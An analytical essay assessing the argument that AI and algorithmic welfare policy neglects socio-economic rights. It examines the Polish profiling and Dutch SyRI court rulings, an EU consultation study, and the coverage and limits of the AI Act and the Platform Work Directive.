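The history of the profiling campaign complicates Niklas's argument. Panoptykon's activists argued from transparency, non-discrimination and privacy, and they persuaded the Polish Commissioner for Human Rights to take the case to the Constitutional Tribunal. In a notice about the case, *The Commissioner's application to the Constitutional Tribunal*, the Commissioner's office objected that the law allowed the use of personal data without adequate guarantees, but credited it with introducing "new effective forms of assistance". That is a strange description of a scheme that shut a third of unemployed people out of most programmes, and it shows how much a data protection argument can leave out.

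On 6 June 2018, five judges of the Constitutional Tribunal unanimously found that parliament had acted unconstitutionally by letting the minister decide how job centres should assign profiles, including which data they should use. The Tribunal's *The management of assistance intended for the unemployed* (2018) bases the ruling on a narrow ground. Article 51 of the constitution requires parliament to set by statute the rules for collecting information about people, and Article 92 limits what it can leave to a minister's regulation. The judges let the provision stay in force for 12 more months.

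The Tribunal rejected the Commissioner's further complaint that people had no separate way to appeal against a profile. Kuba and Staszewska report that, in another order the same day, the Tribunal criticised the lack of full and reliable information about profiling and said this led to treating people as objects. Parliament repealed the scheme in April 2019.

The Dutch ruling on SyRI, the fraud-scoring system, went further but also rested on a civil right. In *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the Hague District Court applied Article 8(2) of the Convention, which allows a state to interfere with private life only if the interference is necessary and proportionate. SyRI gave people points for signs of possible fraud and reported those above a threshold for possible investigation. The government would not reveal the indicators or the model, so neither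 the court nor the people concerned could check them. The law also let agencies combine a very wide range of data without prior independent review. The court found the safeguards too weak to justify the intrusion.

The court accepted that fighting welfare fraud met a pressing social need, and did not require the government to show in advance that SyRI was effective. The government had used SyRI only in so-called problem districts. The court said that this did not necessarily breach Article 8, but that the secrecy around SyRI made it impossible to tell whether the law did enough to prevent bias against poor people or immigrants. Because it decided the case on Article 8, the court did not rule on the specific GDPR provisions or on the rights to a fair trial and an effective remedy.

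### Does this weaken Niklas's case?

Arguments about data helped to end two schemes that governments used mainly on people with little money or power, which weakens Niklas's claim that privacy and data protection deal with narrow informational harms. A campaigner who can afford only one lawsuit should probably still start with privacy.

The rulings are weaker evidence that socio-economic rights would have failed, because neither court decided such a claim. The Polish application relied on rights to a court, an appeal, private life and data protection, and did not mention the right to work. Lawyers tend to plead what they expect judges to accept, and in the Netherlands individuals cannot enforce the constitution's provision on social security. The outcomes therefore partly reflect which claims are easy to bring. Lawyers have a good reason to prefer those claims, though. If the Commissioner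 had sued over the right to work, the government could have cited its limited budget, an argument that would not have answered the charge that a rule was missing from a statute.

The victories were also easier to reverse than they look. According to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur, parliament could have fixed the defect by moving the list of data into the statute, which would have left the algorithm's other departures from the law in place. Kuba and Staszewska likewise warn that profiling could return, because parliament repealed it for formal reasons. The Dutch government did not appeal, according to Privacy First, one of the claimants. But it responded by proposing legislation that Appelman, Ó Fathaigh and van Hoboken (2021), in *Social Welfare, Risk Profiling and Fundamental Rights*, consider arguably more invasive. Neither ruling obliged either government to give anyone more help.

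At the end of the GISWatch chapter, Niklas recommends that campaigners use privacy, non-discrimination and socio-economic rights together, so he does not want them to give up the arguments that won in court. He also recommends that digital rights groups work with anti-poverty organisations, as he and Gangadharan had already suggested in *Between Antidiscrimination and Data* (2018).

The SyRI campaign came close to this model. It began in 2018 as a fairly conventional privacy case, according to an OpenGlobalRights article by the director of a New York University project on digital welfare states. The largest Dutch trade union then joined and campaigned in two poor districts of Rotterdam. Alston, in his UN role, worked with the New York project on a brief to the court that raised the right to social security. The director, who is hardly neutral, credits the union and the UN with changing the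 focus of the case and attracting much more press coverage. Rotterdam and several other municipalities stopped using SyRI in 2019, before the judgment. The combination seems to have helped outside the courtroom, though the court decided the case on privacy.

Niklas also thinks that campaigners should sometimes demand that a harmful system be abolished rather than improved, as in the profiling campaign. He offers no firm test for when to do this, but in the HIIG article he suggests considering how much discretion a decision needs, the rule of law, and the likely harm to people and their rights. Abolition also has drawbacks. The ministry claimed that the algorithm had made decisions more uniform across job centres, and without it caseworkers again have more freedom to choose whom to help. Abolishing e-WUŚ would make sense only if the state insured everyone, and campaigners would need the right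 to health to argue for that.

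## Does AI policy neglect socio-economic rights?

The Polish and Dutch rulings show which arguments persuaded judges, but they are poor evidence of what people discuss when they make AI policy. To study those discussions, Niklas and Gangadharan interviewed European campaigners, and Niklas and Dencik later analysed responses to a European Commission consultation. The EU has since passed laws on AI and on platform work, which can help show whether the gap he found still exists.

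### What campaigners talked about

Gangadharan and Niklas interviewed 30 people, mostly senior staff, from 28 civil society organisations in the EU between August 2017 and March 2018 for *Decentering technology in discourse on discrimination* (2019). They had planned to ask about "algorithmic discrimination", but the people in their four pilot interviews did not recognise the idea, so they broadened their questions to technology, data and discrimination in general.

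They sorted the answers using the philosopher Nancy Fraser's theory of justice. Fraser distinguishes three kinds of injustice: unfair distribution of money and goods, disrespect for a social group, and exclusion from political decisions. Each can make the others worse, and each stops people from taking part in society as equals. The theory suits the subject because it starts from what happens to people and treats technology as only one possible cause.

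Organisations that worked on poverty, migration or minority rights mostly talked about access to services, violence and prejudice. They brought up technology when it created an obstacle. One interviewee described a migrant mother in Poland who could not enrol her child in kindergarten online because the child had no national ID number. Another described an agreement under which the British health service shared data with the Home Office, which led many migrants to avoid health care. Some expected automation to make welfare offices worse, but claimants already felt powerless there.

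Digital and consumer rights groups presented mass surveillance and companies that broke data protection law as threats to everyone. One interviewee said that privacy could attract support from both sides of politics, whereas discrimination was a progressive cause, and that their organisation had no mandate "to speak out against racism".

The two camps sometimes disagreed. Anti-poverty and human rights groups wanted governments to collect more data on ethnicity and other traits because they needed it to prove inequality, but digital rights groups were wary of this.

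On this evidence, socio-economic rights may have dropped out of the AI debate because the people who followed technology policy did not work on poverty, and the people who worked on poverty thought they had more urgent problems than algorithms. This is plausible, but the study is small. The researchers found some interviewees through referrals, spoke only to professional organisations and included none from Southern Europe. They also looked for Fraser's categories, so it is not surprising that they found two of them (political exclusion hardly came up). The interviews ended just as the Cambridge Analytica scandal broke, before the GDPR took effect, so campaigners may well talk differently now.

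### The consultation on the White Paper

The European Commission published its White Paper on AI in February 2020 as a first step towards legislation. It wrote that AI could support "social rights", but mentioned health care, benefits and jobs only in passing. It treated discrimination mainly as a problem of biased data and faulty design.

Officials elsewhere in Brussels paid more attention to socio-economic issues, but the EU mostly dealt with them in separate documents from the ones that led to the AI Act. In *European Artificial Intelligence Policy*, a 2020 working paper, Niklas and Dencik found more than 240 EU legal and policy documents from 2018 that mentioned AI, and almost 170 from 2019. Some of the Commission's social policy plans covered the monitoring of workers, algorithmic management and social protection for people who work through apps. These plans drew on the European Pillar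 of Social Rights, a non-binding list of 20 principles from 2017 that includes fair wages and an adequate minimum income.

The public consultation on the White Paper ran until June 2020 and drew 1,215 contributions. Niklas and Dencik searched the questionnaire answers for keywords, with these results:

| Term | Mentions |
|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | 249 |
| Privacy | 226 |
| Discrimination | 196 |
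| Healthcare | 129 |
| Housing | 8 |
| Labour or workers' rights | 2 |
| Social rights (or similar terms) | 1 |
| Social security or protection | 1 |

They then closely read the submissions of 74 organisations, along with four opinions from EU bodies. More than 40 of these texts discussed data protection and non-discrimination. Fifteen submissions referred explicitly to socio-economic rights, several of them only to warn about discrimination. The European Women's Lobby, for example, focused on bias built into software.

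Trade unions had the most to say about work. All ten in the sample warned that AI lets employers monitor staff, and industriAll, a federation of industrial unions, objected that automated hiring and firing can leave workers unable to argue their case. Some of the unions' demands were procedural, such as control over personal data or a right to negotiate over algorithms. Others were financial, such as industriAll's call for a European fund to support workers and regions that lose out from automation.

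Many kinds of organisation discussed public services, but only six submissions connected them with rights. Most expected AI to help, for example by giving patients faster care. But a body representing French social security institutions wanted the EU to classify all of social security as high-risk, and Access Now, a digital rights group, wanted a ban on systems that decide on their own who gets essential public services. Access Now's proposal does not quite match the 2019 interviews, since it shows a digital rights group defending access to benefits.

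Niklas and Dencik offer several explanations for the neglect. The EU has always put the common market first, which leaves socio-economic rights in an awkward position. Technology policy is largely about managing risks and funding innovation, so it attracts organisations that specialise in those areas, many of which lack expertise in welfare or employment. Privacy and bias also lend themselves to technical fixes that companies and regulators already understand. Niklas and Dencik do not test these explanations against one another, though their interviews with campaigners give some support to the one about expertise.

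### How much do the counts prove?

The keyword table exaggerates the neglect of socio-economic rights. The questionnaire consisted of 16 closed and 10 open questions about innovation, regulation, safety and liability. Its ready-made answers mentioned fundamental rights and discrimination, and one question concerned workers' rights, but it made no overt reference to socio-economic rights. People tend to answer in the vocabulary of the question. Niklas and Dencik acknowledge that the consultation left little room for the subject. The counts therefore partly reflect the Commission's priorities rather than the respondents'.

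Keyword counts also miss concerns that people express in other words. The answers contained "workers" 49 times and "trade union" 38 times, but "labour rights" or "workers' rights" only twice. A union that demands a say over scheduling software is defending a right even if it doesn't use the term. The answers mentioned healthcare 129 times and education 108 times, not far behind data protection at 147. Some of those answers were probably about medical innovation and digital skills, but a count can't separate them from worries about who gets treatment.

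The close reading is better evidence than the keyword search, and it shows a smaller gap. Privacy leads social rights by 226 to 1 in the keyword search, but data protection and non-discrimination lead by only about three to one in the submissions the researchers read in full. Many organisations had attached their own papers, in which they could choose what to discuss.

The researchers chose organisations partly for their relevance to socio-economic rights, and read 10 of the 22 trade union submissions but only 15 of the 222 from companies. The figure of 15 in 74 is therefore more likely too high than too low as an estimate of how often organisations raised these rights. This strengthens the main claim, because about four fifths did not mention socio-economic rights explicitly even in a sample tilted towards interested parties. However, comparisons between types of organisation are less reliable,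 since the 15 companies were not typical of the 222.

The study therefore supports the fairly narrow conclusion that socio-economic rights were marginal in one EU consultation in 2020. Niklas goes further in his later LSE post, where he infers a "systemic lack" of these rights in human rights frameworks for AI. One consultation cannot establish that, especially one whose organisers barely asked about the subject.

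### What the AI Act covers

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024. It sorts AI systems by risk, bans a few uses outright and imposes most of its duties on systems that it classes as high-risk. Its list of high-risk uses, in Annex III, includes many of the areas that Niklas thought policymakers were neglecting:

- Public benefits and services: systems that authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential assistance, including health care, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim it.
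- Other essential services: credit scoring, the pricing of life and health insurance, and the handling of emergency calls.
- Employment: systems for recruitment, promotion, dismissal, allocating tasks and monitoring performance.
- Education: systems that decide on admissions, grade students or watch for cheating.

The preamble names the right to social protection as a reason for including benefits, so the complaint that AI policy ignores these areas no longer applies to the EU's main AI law.

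The Act's definition of AI, however, leaves out much of the software that concerned Niklas. According to the preamble, the Act should not cover systems that only carry out rules written by people. Poland's profiling tool added up points that officials had chosen, so it would probably fall outside the Act. The same goes for many benefit calculators, which can also harm people. In 2021 the French family benefits agency admitted that changes to its software had caused delays or errors for 1 to 2 per cent of the around six million people receiving a housing allowance. One woman borrowed from friends and bought less food after the agency wrongly cut her payment.

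When the Act does apply, most of the protection is procedural. The developer must manage risks, check the data for bias, keep records and make human oversight possible. The agency using the system must assign oversight to competent staff and tell people that it is using the system to make decisions about them. Someone who suffers a significant adverse effect on their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask for an explanation of the system's role in the decision. Employers must inform workers and their representatives before introducing a high-risk system.

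One of the Act's few outright bans has, since February 2025, prohibited employers from using AI to infer their workers' emotions, except for medical or safety reasons. This is more than a procedural requirement, because an employer cannot avoid the ban by explaining the system or asking for consent. However, it protects workers from an intrusion without improving their pay.

The fundamental rights impact assessment, in Article 27, comes closest to what Niklas wanted. Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must describe how it will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what harm they might suffer and what it will do if that harm occurs. Private companies that provide public services have the same duty, as do banks and insurers for credit scoring and for life and health insurance. Ordinary private employers do not have this duty, even if they use AI to hire and fire people.

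The fundamental rights to be assessed include socio-economic ones, because Article 34 of the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights covers social security and housing assistance. A conscientious official could therefore ask whether a new system will leave claimants without enough to live on. But Article 27 of the AI Act sets no minimum that claimants must be left with. In the invented example of a benefit that pays 600 a month but should pay 800, the agency could complete the assessment honestly and still pay 600.

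This may reflect the limits of the EU's legal powers rather than neglect. The EU passed the Act largely under its power to build a single market, and its treaties leave the basic design of social security to member states, which limited what the Act could do about benefits. The reliance on market powers still fits Niklas and Dencik's point about the priority of the market.

### When the duties apply

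Claimants cannot yet rely on most of these protections. The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which entered into force a few days earlier, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III. The delay covers the duties of developers and agencies, including the impact assessment. The right to an explanation is in a different chapter, but it depends on the high-risk classification, so it probably has little practical effect before December 2027.

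Legislators blamed the delay partly on missing technical standards, which describe how developers can comply. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, records that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one harmonised standard, on quality management.

Older systems may be exempt for longer. A developer that has lawfully put a type of system on the market before the rules apply can keep supplying that type without meeting them, as long as the design does not change significantly. The 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. A welfare agency that buys software in 2027 could therefore have years before it has to comply.

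The 2026 regulation also makes the impact assessment easier to complete. An agency may now copy in relevant parts of its data protection assessment, and the EU's AI Office will supply a questionnaire template. This avoids duplicated work, but it could also encourage the habit that Niklas criticises, because an official who starts from a data protection form is likely to think about data. The effect will depend largely on whether the template includes questions about what happens to people's income.

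### Human Rights Watch's objections

Human Rights Watch's *How the EU’s Flawed Artificial Intelligence Regulation Endangers the Social Safety Net* (2021) is the best-developed criticism of the draft Act on social security grounds. The organisation thanks Niklas for expert advice, so it is not independent support for him. But its objections were specific enough to compare with the law that the EU adopted in 2024.

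| Objection to the 2021 draft | The Act as adopted |
|---|---|
| The ban on social scoring applied only to public authorities and might not cover fraud scores or job scores | The ban also applies to private bodies, but still does not clearly cover scores that an agency uses for their original purpose |
| Agencies that bought software off the shelf had few duties | Agencies must assess the effects on rights, provide oversight and register their use of the system |
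| People had no redress if faulty software cost them a benefit | People can complain to a regulator and ask for an explanation, but the Act does not itself entitle them to a new decision |
| Developers of welfare software could certify their own products | Largely unchanged |
| Member states could not add stronger protections | Largely unchanged, though they may pass laws that are more favourable to workers |

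The EU met much of the second objection, which matters because a welfare agency knows far more than a software company about how a late payment affects people. It also made progress on the third. The Act still relies on companies to assess their own products for certification, except for some biometric systems.

The largest remaining gap is that the EU did not adopt two Human Rights Watch proposals that would have brought the law closer to a substantive standard. One was a strong presumption against using algorithms to delay or deny benefits. The other was for impact assessments to examine whether a system lowers overall benefit levels or makes benefits less available to groups such as informal workers. An agency could still voluntarily check the effect on benefit levels under Article 27 by testing the system on past claims.

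### The Platform Work Directive

The EU has gone further on platform work, such as food delivery and taxi driving. The draft directive that Niklas discussed became law in October 2024 as Directive (EU) 2024/2831. Like the draft's, its rules on algorithms are mostly procedural safeguards. For example, a human must make any decision to suspend or close a worker's account.

Some of the rules prohibit platforms from processing data about a worker's emotional state or private conversations, or using personal data to predict whether someone will join a union. They also prohibit platforms from using automated systems in ways that put undue pressure on workers or endanger their health.

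The directive's most important provision for pay concerns employment status and has little to do with algorithms. Many platforms treat their workers as self-employed, which excludes them from minimum wages, paid holidays and other protections that national law gives to employees. Under the directive, the law presumes that someone is an employee if the facts indicate that a platform controls and directs their work, and the platform has to prove otherwise. The directive does not set a wage, but it can bring couriers under the laws that do. It is a better model for Niklas's argument than the AI Act because it connects rules about software to existing rights to material goods.

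Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, so there is hardly any evidence yet of its effects. These will depend largely on how each country defines control and direction, and on whether labour inspectors and courts have the resources to apply the presumption.
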